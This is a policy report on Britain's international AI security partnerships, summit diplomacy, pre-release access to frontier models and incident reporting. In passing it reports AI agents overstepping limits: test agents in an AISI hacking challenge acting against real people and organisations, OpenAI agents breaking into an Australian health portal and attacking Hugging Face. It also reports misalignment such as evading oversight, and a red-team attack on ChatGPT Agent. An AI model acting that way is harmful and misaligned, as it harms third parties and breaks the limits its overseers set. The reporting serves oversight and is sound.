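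The same text contained a plan to work towards a full memorandum on AI safety, but the next agreements were broader. The two countries signed a partnership on growth and innovation in 2025 and reached further agreements on digital technology that December. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom strengthen ties on quantum and digital infrastructure* (2025) included a line saying that the two institutes would continue to collaborate.

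The British account, DSIT's *Stronger tech ties and international agreements on AI to modernise public services* (2025), gave more space to chips and to experts sharing ideas on how to build and run powerful computers. Narayan told Parliament in June 2026 that the supercomputing partnership, which involves Britain's National Supercomputing Centre in Edinburgh, built on the 2024 compute memorandum. The memorandum was the first and vaguest of the Canadian agreements, and it took almost two years to lead to the partnership.

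On 13 October 2026 the governments renewed the safety partnership. Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas:

1. On standards, they will collaborate on rules compatible enough for each country to recognise good security practice in the other, and identify priorities for common international standards.
2. On information, they will improve their arrangements for sharing it, using the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports, and will compare lessons on making their societies more resilient.
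3. On technical work, they will establish regular exchanges about what frontier models can do, what risks are emerging and how to evaluate them. They will also be "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities".

The regular exchanges and the choice of secure channels are real additions. Officials can now send sensitive material by a route that both governments already trust, and someone would notice if the exchanges stopped. But the governments earlier said they would put measures in place for secondments, and after more than two years of partnership they say they are exploring them. The new announcement does not mention the offer of British computing time. That may be an oversight or a matter of drafting style, and staff may already be moving between the institutes. Judging by the two texts alone, though, the governments promised more in the earlier one.

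Canada has also pledged $1 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI safe and reliable, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. The sum is small, but most of the commitments in the joint texts have no figure attached.

### Australia, Norway and other partners

Narayan and Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, signed a memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists three aims, which are to share information and expertise, conduct joint research, and support the Network. Australia's AI Safety Institute was still "being established" at the time, so most of the expertise will at first go from the UK to Australia. Australia gets help setting up a testing body and avoiding some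 of AISI's early mistakes. The UK may later get a partner that tests models in a similar way and can take on some of the work.

The British government said in DSIT's press release, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, that the agreement would "open the door to staff exchanges". The Australian overview does not mention them. The difference is small, but it suggests that neither side had arranged a particular exchange.

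The Norwegian agreement is broader and looser. Narayan and Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's digitalisation minister, signed it in Oslo on 12 November 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, they "committed to explore collaboration" in six "potential areas". One is hosting computing facilities, for which Norway can offer clean energy, and another is linking the two countries' military AI units. AISI and its counterpart AI Norway are to exchange good practice in testing, including on cyber security, and to look for other ways to work together.

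The statement creates no "rights or obligations under international or domestic law", and all the work depends on each side's policies and available resources. Either government could do nothing for a year without breaching its terms. Ministers described AI as a new area of cooperation between the two countries, so a limited first agreement is understandable. Compute is worth watching, because a contract to host British systems in Norway would be easy to identify and would require someone to spend money.

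AISI also signed a memorandum with Singapore's institute in November 2024. When Lloyd listed AISI's agreements in March, she included Singapore and "other international partners" that she did not name. AISI may therefore have unpublished agreements, particularly as she also said that it shares information on national security matters with Britain's security partners.

The UK also has technology agreements with several other governments that cover AI as one subject among many. It signed digital partnerships with Japan in December 2022 and South Korea in November 2023. A declaration with Germany in March 2024 covered AI research alongside fields such as quantum computing, and the Technology Security Initiative with India, from July 2024, covered AI along with telecoms, semiconductors and critical minerals. The partnership that AISI announced in February 2024 with Inria, France's national research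 institute for digital science, was closer to the institute's own work.

In April 2026 Kendall wanted to go further with some of these countries. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that she planned to work with middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada, and that AISI's evaluation of Mythos had attracted foreign interest. A middle power here is a country other than the United States or China that has significant technical or diplomatic weight. Kendall was describing an intention, although the Canadian renewal six months later was consistent with it.

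Pax Silica is an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals, energy and chips for AI. Britain was among the first seven countries to sign its declaration, in December 2025, and 25 had signed by the following August, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026). It could help Britain obtain hardware, but it has no bearing on the safety of the models that run on it.

### Ukraine, where the exchange is clearer

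On 24 August 2026 Burnham and Volodymyr Zelensky agreed a partnership on military AI. Like the others, it "does not create legally binding obligations", according to the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*. It covers work between the two governments, between their companies and between their universities. The governments plan to begin with pilot projects and to bring forward further arrangements "within the next few months". This deadline is vague, but more specific than anything in the agreements with Norway and Australia.

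Each side also has something the other lacks. Ukraine has experience of fighting a war in which both armies use drones and AI, while Britain can contribute engineering, industry and research. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology* (2026) describes British start-ups, researchers and engineers gaining access to insights from Avengers, a Ukrainian military AI platform. Ukraine would have had little reason to open that platform to foreign companies without an agreement, so this promise changes what Ukraine does.

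The comparison is not quite fair to AISI's partners, since a country at war has unusual reasons to move quickly. But it shows that an agreement can be specific without being binding. The wartime agreement was specific because both governments could say what they wanted.

A similar idea came up at a London discussion in December 2025, recorded in the British Foreign Policy Group's *Expert roundtable*. Vidya Ramesh, a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had concluded that Britain should seek partnerships that go deeper than buying in compute and talent. She wanted two-way cooperation with the United States on national security, and a shift in the long-standing partnerships with Australia and Canada from AI security towards innovation and commercial use.

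The agreements that ministers signed with those two countries in 2026 instead kept security at the centre. This was defensible, given how quickly models improved at hacking that year. But Ramesh's argument also applies within security, where Britain could ask each partner for something specific, such as a specialist team or tests in languages that AISI's staff do not speak.

### What the bilateral texts share and leave out

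The agreements between testing institutes are very similar. All of them include exchanging information about what models can do and good practice in evaluating them. Most mention staff exchanges, but usually without committing to them. In 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to "explore" exchanges, and the Australian memorandum would "open the door" to them. None of the published texts specifies how many people would move or by when.

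These promises are still worthwhile. Much of the skill in testing a model is hard to write down, such as knowing when a poor score comes from a badly built test rather than a weak model. A tester who spends six months in another institute takes that knowledge along. The agreements also require little of each country, which helps to explain why countries sign so readily. But institutes with similar jobs have good reasons to talk anyway, so the agreements probably speed up cooperation more than they create it.

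None of these agreements guarantees the UK access to new models. Norway and Australia cannot offer it because neither has a leading developer. The United States has leading developers, but its government has not promised to refrain from interfering with the UK's access to their models. A short clause could help, such as one requiring notice and consultation before either government asks a developer to withhold a model. Even a non-binding clause would be useful, because a government that ignored it would at least have to explain why.

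Few of the agreements set deadlines. The Technology Prosperity Deal has the most detailed timetable, with a ministerial working group to be set up within six months and a review within twelve. But both periods start only when the deal becomes operative, so delay in the trade talks delays them too. None of the agreements includes penalties. Either side can leave the Prosperity Deal by giving notice, and if the two cannot agree on an end date, it lapses after 180 days.

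The lack of penalties does little harm when countries promise to swap staff or compare methods, because both sides benefit as they go along and would lose by stopping. Negotiating a penalty would take months and would probably make ministers promise less. The lack of penalties matters more when one side has to restrain itself for the other's benefit, as the United States does when it lets a foreign body examine its companies' newest models.

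### The summits

Agreements among many countries could in principle put more pressure on developers, because developers care about more than one market. The summit series that began at Bletchley in November 2023 was the first serious attempt to get governments to work together on frontier AI. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa, a law lecturer at the University of Nottingham, describes the Bletchley declaration as a political commitment to identify shared risks and build a common understanding of them from evidence. It did not require any government to regulate anything. Its practical results came from what participants set up around it, including AISI, a shared scientific report and the expectation of another summit.

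The next summit, which Britain hosted jointly with South Korea in May 2024, produced the firmest promises of the series, all from companies. Sixteen developers agreed to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. They agreed to set out which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also agreed to publish a safety framework by the following summit, so anyone could check whether they had done it on time.

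Many of the companies published frameworks in time, but some did not, and no government could penalise them. Each company had also kept the right to decide what level of risk was intolerable. Even so, outsiders can hold a developer to a public framework, and several companies might have taken much longer to write one without the summit.

In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration in Paris on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain and the United States refused. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Rachovitsa sees the refusal as part of a sharp turn away from AI safety and towards American priorities. She links it to AISI's change of name that month and to a proposal by the two countries to drop "safety" from the Network's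 name too. Members initially rejected the proposal, but the Network's current name does not include the word.

Her account is strongest on bias and discrimination, which ministers did remove from AISI's remit. It is weaker on the most severe risks, because she defines AI security as protecting AI systems from outside attackers. AISI also studies systems that escape human oversight, which can happen without an attacker.

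Refusing to sign the Paris text had little direct effect on what Britain does, since signing would not have obliged it to do anything. But the refusal damaged Britain's standing as a convener. Britain is now asking the G20 to join it in a Manchester Compact, and some of the governments it needs will remember that it declined to join 60 others in 2025.

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The Bletchley meeting was a "Safety Summit", Paris was an "Action Summit" and New Delhi was an "Impact Summit". The wider agenda has made the meetings more attractive to countries whose main worry is being left out of AI's benefits. It has also left less time for frontier AI risk, which Britain originally wanted governments to discuss.

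### Shared scientific advice

The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers might reduce them. Britain proposed the report at the first AI summit, at Bletchley, and has provided operational support for it. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. About 100 experts worked on the January 2025 edition, with advice from a panel nominated by 30 countries, including the United States and China, and by the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. That edition groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society, such as job losses or dependence on a few suppliers. A second edition followed in February 2026.

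The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, and no government has to act on its findings. A participating country mainly gives up the ability to claim that nobody has looked at the evidence. The benefit is modest but probably real, because officials from rival countries find it easier to discuss a danger when their own nominees have already commented on a shared description of it.

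In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the support of every member state. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, not as government delegates. They are to assess the risks, opportunities and effects of AI in an annual report to the Dialogue, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, scientists and campaigners. Lennon writes in *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance* that participants are meant to exchange good practice, make national approaches more compatible and share information about significant AI incidents.

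The argument for the UN bodies is that they include countries left out of other initiatives. Lennon cites a 2024 UN report that found 118 countries belonged to none of the significant international initiatives on AI governance and only seven, including Britain, belonged to all of them. Most of the 118 will never build a frontier model, but their hospitals and banks will use such models and face attacks from criminals.

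Membership changes very little for the UK. The General Assembly limited both bodies to non-military uses of AI, and the panel's reports must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The panel's work also partly overlaps with the report that the UK supports. If the two reviews reach similar conclusions, they could reinforce each other, and the UN's would carry more weight in countries that see the summits as a rich-world project. The risk is that the same few hundred specialists write both.

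### The G7 and the OECD

The G7 countries launched the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023. Its main product is a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, they should assess risks before and after release, report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, and invest in security. The OECD collects companies' reports on how they follow it. Rachovitsa notes that many of the first to report had also made the Seoul commitments.

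A common reporting template lets readers compare developers' answers, which is difficult when each company designs its own document. But reporting is voluntary and companies describe their own conduct, so a developer with something to hide can give a bland answer or none. The member governments have promised even less than the companies, since the code is not addressed to them.

Britain is also linked to the OECD through the Global Partnership on AI, which it helped found in 2020 to turn principles for responsible AI into practical projects. The group has since merged its work with the OECD's. Rachovitsa regards the OECD as a reliable forum for turning political statements into practices that countries can write into their own rules. The OECD's record on other subjects, including tax, supports this view, though that work took many years.

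### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only arrangement here that could legally require Britain to act. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drafted it with countries from outside Europe, including the United States, Canada and Japan, but not China. British officials helped negotiate the text. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, developed HUDERIA, an accompanying method for assessing how an AI system might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

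A country that ratifies the convention must have measures to identify, prevent and reduce such effects throughout an AI system's life. It must make remedies available to people whose rights an AI system has violated, set up effective oversight, and consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. Within two years of joining, it must report to the other parties on what it has done. Most of the bilateral texts do not contain both duties and a deadline.

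The UK had not ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention a year after signing it. Until it ratifies, it is only obliged not to undermine the treaty's purpose. The convention will not enter into force for any signatory until five have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members.

Ratifying the convention would help a person wrongly refused a benefit by a council's software more than it would help AISI. The convention's duties apply most directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each country may choose how to address the risks from other companies. The convention does not cover national defence, and a country need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also mostly exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights.

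A developer training a dangerous model in California could therefore fall largely outside the convention, even if both Britain and the United States ratified it. The convention provides no court of its own, so parties that disagree about what it requires are to settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means.

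## Access to new models before release

Pre-release access can take very different forms, and none of the UK's agreements with other governments secures it. Some models never go on public sale, so their "release" has to mean the day the first outside customers get them. Testers may also receive a different copy from the one customers later use. In November 2025, for instance, AISI reported on tests that included a copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 saved before its launch. What testers can learn depends mostly on how much the developer shares with them.

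### Four degrees of access

The most limited form of access is early use of the finished product. Testers send requests through the same app or programming interface that customers will use, with the safeguards switched on. They can test whether the public version refuses dangerous requests and whether an outsider can hijack it. CAISI's staff had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's computer, and used it to learn how the system worked. They later attacked the released version and found two previously unknown flaws, which they combined into an attack that succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

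This kind of access adds little danger, because anyone with a subscription will soon have the same access. But it leaves a large gap in testing, because when a model refuses to plan a cyber-attack, testers can't tell whether it has the skill to do so.

To close that gap, a developer can let testers use the model with some or all of its safeguards removed. Testers learn roughly what a criminal would gain by defeating the safeguards or stealing the model. Repeating a test with the safeguards on shows how much protection they add. This kind of access carries a much higher security risk, since a stolen password or a careless experiment could lead to an unrestricted model being used against real targets.

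AISI's own accident happened under such conditions in July 2026, when agents acted against real people and organisations. The institute had run one hacking challenge 122 times, with some safety filters off and open internet access, and 10 of the runs went wrong. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and resumed most of its testing around the start of October after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

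A developer can also share information about training, such as what data it used, what behaviour it rewarded and what it tried to remove. This helps testers interpret results. For example, a model may do badly on questions about dangerous biology because the developer left that material out of its training data, or because the developer trained it to refuse. Leaving the material out is usually harder to undo than training the model to refuse. Testers may also want to know whether the model saw their questions during training. The risk of sharing this information is mainly commercial, because a leak could help a rival copy methods that were expensive to develop.

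Testers have the fullest access when they hold a copy of the model's weights. They can then study the model's internal workings, train it further to see whether its safeguards survive, and run tests that the developer cannot watch. Anyone who stole the weights could do all of this too. An institute that held the weights of several unreleased models would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. Testers can reduce the danger by working on the weights at the developer's premises, though this makes them somewhat less independent.

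Having one of these degrees of access does not guarantee having the others. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model possesses it completely but may know almost nothing about its training. The UK therefore already has the fullest kind of access to the leading Chinese open models, without needing anyone's permission. AISI's access to closed American models seems to consist mostly of using them, often with safeguards removed, and so to depend on the developer's continuing consent.

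### What AISI learned from two OpenAI models

The best recent example of what access yields is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network where people or AI agents can practise attacks without harming anyone. It imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review its security. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the work took five months, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

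Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted route for the attacker to find, and its network had stronger protection. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details. Its objective was to gain administrative control of the part that held the company's research, and AISI gave it no further help. The OpenAI models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so this was the second degree of access.

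| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Within eight months, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed a simulated attack on a network that specialists had tried to secure. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI saw both models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier simulations.

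Judging by the median costs, all 23 successful runs together cost about $7,000, so computing costs were a minor constraint compared with the five months of building and the need for OpenAI's permission. Time could be a bigger constraint than computing costs, because GPT-6 Astra's 11 attempts would have taken nearly three weeks if run one after another. Testers who have a model for only a few days therefore need to run many attempts at once.

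AISI and the NCSC attached substantial caveats to the results. The network had automated protection but no security staff watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off one set of Windows defences because it did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which is unusual for a modern company. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model could break in from outside or evade a good security team. AISI plans a new version with separate starting points inside and outside the network.

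Some of the test's limits may instead cause it to understate what the models can do. AISI regards the results as a minimum, since a larger budget or a human guiding the agent might improve them. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The setup error weakens the comparison with real attacks, but if GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network as the Astra models, the error doesn't explain why Sol always failed and they always succeeded.

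OpenAI confirmed that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI put the model on sale two weeks before AISI published its findings, with tighter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests and extra vetting for customers who wanted fuller access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI's early findings may have influenced those safeguards, although neither organisation has shown that they did.

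The benefit to Britain's defenders is clearer. Haigh expects open-weight models with similar hacking skills to appear during 2027, so British organisations have some months to prepare. He advised them to treat any assessment of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. For warning these organisations, testing without the safeguards mattered more than testing early. AISI could have run the same test a fortnight after the launch and still given most of the warning, but a customer with the public version could not have run it at all. A short delay in access does much less damage than a refusal, except where the developer needs the results to fix something before launch.

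### The dispute of 2026

The Star reported that in April the AI Security Institute (AISI) published findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, which no other foreign government body had received. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, vulnerable networks once it had access to them, but recorded that it got stuck on another of the test ranges. Although these findings were limited, security experts cited them widely.

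On 12 June Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The two shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was for general use. To be sure of complying, Anthropic suspended both for every customer. The government cited national security. Anthropic believed the order was prompted by research on a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said this research had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* that more than 50 security professionals had asked for the order to be lifted, arguing that it deprived defenders of good tools.

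The June order did not stop AISI from seeing the models early. Lloyd told the House of Lords four days later that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. The US government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered American officials more early access. AISI must have had Mythos 5 again by late July, because that model was one of those in the hacking test that went wrong. But the order showed that Washington could cut off every foreign user within days. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

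AISI first went without pre-release access to a new model on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and stated that it was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model for testing and that unnamed British officials feared a wider protectionist shift. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

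Later that month de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee confirming the gap in access. Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. De Zoete wrote that AISI could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This is a reasonable defence on capability, because leading developers tend to reach similar levels within months of each other. It is weaker on safeguards and unsupervised behaviour, which differ between companies, so testing GPT-6 Astra reveals little about them in Mythos 5.1.

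Politico first reported the White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 September. According to CNA, Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. An unnamed British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI declined to comment and the White House did not respond. These reports are good evidence that the request was made, but its date, exact terms and duration are not public.

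It is even less clear how far the companies complied. Politico's evidence that Anthropic had gone along with the request was that it had withheld Mythos 5.1 (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*), but that decision was already three weeks old. Anthropic had written at the launch that it was working with the US government to extend access to more "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible". This suggests that officials had a say from the start, but does not prove that they ordered AISI's exclusion. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) called the September report the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, but this may have been the same refusal reported twice.

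The senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". AISI's early tests of Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra seem to contradict that, unless US agencies had finished first each time. The concern was fair, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software is safest when few people have access to it until the flaws are repaired. The day before Politico's report, Australia had disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. AISI's accident in July was another possible reason for US caution, although the official's reported explanation did not include it.

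British officials played down the effect. In a statement carried by Business Standard, the government said it was still working closely with the US government and both companies, and said of AI's risks that "no country can tackle them alone". This did not really answer the American argument, which was about who should see a model first. The two positions are compatible if the American review is short.

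In October Narayan announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He did not list the others, and ministers have never confirmed that AISI had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1, The Indian Express reported. Gemini is Google's model, and the reported request had concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic, so naming it was weak evidence that any access had been restored. AISI's early test of GPT-6.2 Astra is much better evidence that access to OpenAI's models was restored, but it doesn't show what AISI now receives from Anthropic. The 17-day interruption that Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe could have been longer or shorter in practice.

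### Voluntary agreements with developers

Ministers could try to strengthen AISI's existing arrangements. Developers have good reasons to take part, since AISI finds faults for them at public expense and government testing reassures customers. In September those reasons were enough to get AISI access to GPT-6 Astra before release but not to Mythos 5.1, although it worked with both developers.

A firmer agreement could specify what level of access AISI gets, for how many days before launch, and how soon a developer must explain a refusal. It could even be a contract with damages. In September the White House reportedly made a request rather than issuing an order, and a contract would help a company that wanted to resist a request. A contract would probably have achieved nothing against an order like the one in June, because a developer will obey its own government and pay any damages. Developers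 also have little obvious reason to sign a contract when they can already get AISI's help without promising anything.

### A guarantee from the US government

At a minimum, the US government could give notice of any restriction. If the request already existed by 22 September, notice would have let Burnham raise the matter when he met Donald Trump in New York that day, two days before the story broke, though AISI would still have had to wait.

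A promise of simultaneous review would be more useful. AISI and CAISI would get each model on the same day, and AISI would keep its findings secret until American agencies had protected their systems. This would address the stated American concern. If the US government insisted on reviewing models first, the two governments could set a maximum delay, such as two weeks. Either arrangement would have helped AISI in September if the administration had kept to it.

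A US guarantee might not have prevented the interruption in June, because American negotiators would almost certainly want an exception for national security, which was the reason the government gave then. A guarantee would also need to exempt AISI's staff explicitly, because an order covering "any foreign national" could apply even to British testers working alongside Americans in Washington. The UK would have to show that it could protect what it received, and in September it was still repairing its test systems after the July accident. Still, this option deals directly with the government that interrupted access, and a simultaneous review would require very little of the United States.

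### Testing as a condition of sale

A ban on selling models in Britain before AISI had tested them would need new legislation. The EU has given itself legal powers to evaluate models, but British ministers have been reluctant to do the same. When asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, said existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). On 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

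Such a law would not have affected Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was not offering the model to anyone in Britain, so there was no sale to forbid. The law would also not apply to other models reserved for American customers, and those may well be the ones AISI most wants to see.

The law would have mattered more on 22 September, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If the White House had been holding those models back from AISI, neither company could have sold them in Britain, and both would have had a commercial reason to press Washington for a quick review. But British firms would have waited while their competitors abroad used the new models, and the US government, already disputing Britain's online safety rules, might have treated the ban as a trade barrier. A condition of sale would be a reasonable way to stop a developer from skipping AISI out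 of convenience, but in a dispute between governments, Britain would suffer much of the harm from enforcing it.

### Expertise that others want

The remaining approach is to make AISI so good at testing that developers and the US government would lose out by excluding it. Some evidence suggests this works. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told Parliament that AISI was one of the few laboratories in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC in October that Britain was well placed to help lead work on AI safety guidelines. AISI also has several times CAISI's budget, so American officials can get tests from it that they would otherwise have to pay for.

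AISI's reputation for expertise did not prevent the interruption to its access in September. Anthropic and the White House both knew how useful AISI had been in April, but it still went without Mythos 5.1. At best, its reputation helped to shorten the interruption. Expertise gives others a reason to share a model, but they can still decide they have a stronger reason to withhold it.

This expertise also goes out of date quickly. AISI expected the Zero Energy test to be useful for much longer, but the first models to succeed did so in every completed run. Testers who miss a generation of models will find it harder to design the next test, so a long interruption in access would weaken the expertise that is supposed to protect that access. The government would do best to ask Washington for simultaneous review now, while AISI has results that American officials can use.

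## Sharing warnings and reporting incidents

A country that cannot test a model before release can still protect itself if someone warns it in time. Warnings are easier to share than access, because AISI can tell Norway what a model did without handing over the model. Officials who promise to "share information" on AI risk may mean any of four things, and each needs different handling.

### What there is to share

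| Information | Who usually holds it | Who needs it | How soon | Main harm if it gets out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Developers, AISI, CAISI | Other testing bodies, cyber defence agencies | Days or weeks | Criminals learn which model to use and how to get past its safeguards |
| Undisclosed software flaws | Developers whose models find them, security researchers, intelligence agencies | Whoever maintains the software, then its users | Hours or days | Attackers use the flaw before anyone repairs it |
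| Intelligence about attackers | Intelligence agencies, security firms, developers | Likely targets and their governments | Hours, if an attack has begun | Attackers discover who is watching them and change their methods |
| Incident reports | Developers, testing bodies, sometimes victims | The organisations affected and their governments, then other developers | About a day for a first notice | Lawsuits, embarrassment, copycat attacks |

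Test results are the easiest to share, and AISI already publishes many of them. Most of the danger comes from disclosing the methods behind them. Defenders benefit from knowing that a model can take over a small company network, but the exact prompts that defeated its safeguards mainly help criminals until the developer fixes the fault.

Software flaws are more urgent. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the time between a flaw being detected and exploited had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Even if the true figure is several days, a warning that sits in a ministry over a weekend may arrive too late. The people who can repair the flaw usually work for a software company, so whoever finds it should contact them directly.

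Publishing a flaw in a system that nobody uses yet does little harm. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. The discovery cut the estimated work of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it from an American standards process the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* (2026). Being equally open about a flaw in encryption that banks rely on could be reckless.

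Sharing intelligence about attackers can expose its source. If an agency warns a bank about a server that a criminal group set up yesterday, the group may work out that someone is reading its messages. Agencies therefore often pass on what the recipient can act on, such as an address to block, without explaining how they got it.

Incident reports are the hardest to obtain voluntarily because the organisation that knows most is often the one at fault, and the victim may not know that anything happened.

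### Existing channels

Britain's main channel for secret material is the Five Eyes, which Hengesbaugh describes as an intelligence network that Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US established after the Second World War. The renewed UK-Canada partnership relies on the network for sensitive reports.

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued a public call to business leaders, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence within months. They advised organisations to take unnecessary systems offline, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported software, restrict access to critical systems and rehearse for breaches, and acknowledged that this advice was not new. The call may have helped security staff get funding from their boards, but it placed no specific demands on AI developers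 and created no route for reporting incidents. Three days earlier an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system, and neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had noticed.

The Five Eyes also excludes France, Germany, Japan and most of the other countries Britain works with on AI. Some company channels extend beyond the Five Eyes. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which finds and repairs software flaws, has grown to about 200 organisations, including NATO and ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. But Anthropic runs the project, and no ally has a right to join.

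OpenAI published a framework on 16 September for disclosing misalignment, its term for cases such as models acting without authorisation or evading oversight. Incidents that affect another organisation go on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Slower disclosure has a good security reason, since a public report could lead attackers to an unrepaired flaw, but it also means the public may hear last about the incidents that affect other people most.

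### What the law requires

The EU imposes the broadest reporting duty. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. But the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, so an accident with an experimental model may fall outside it.

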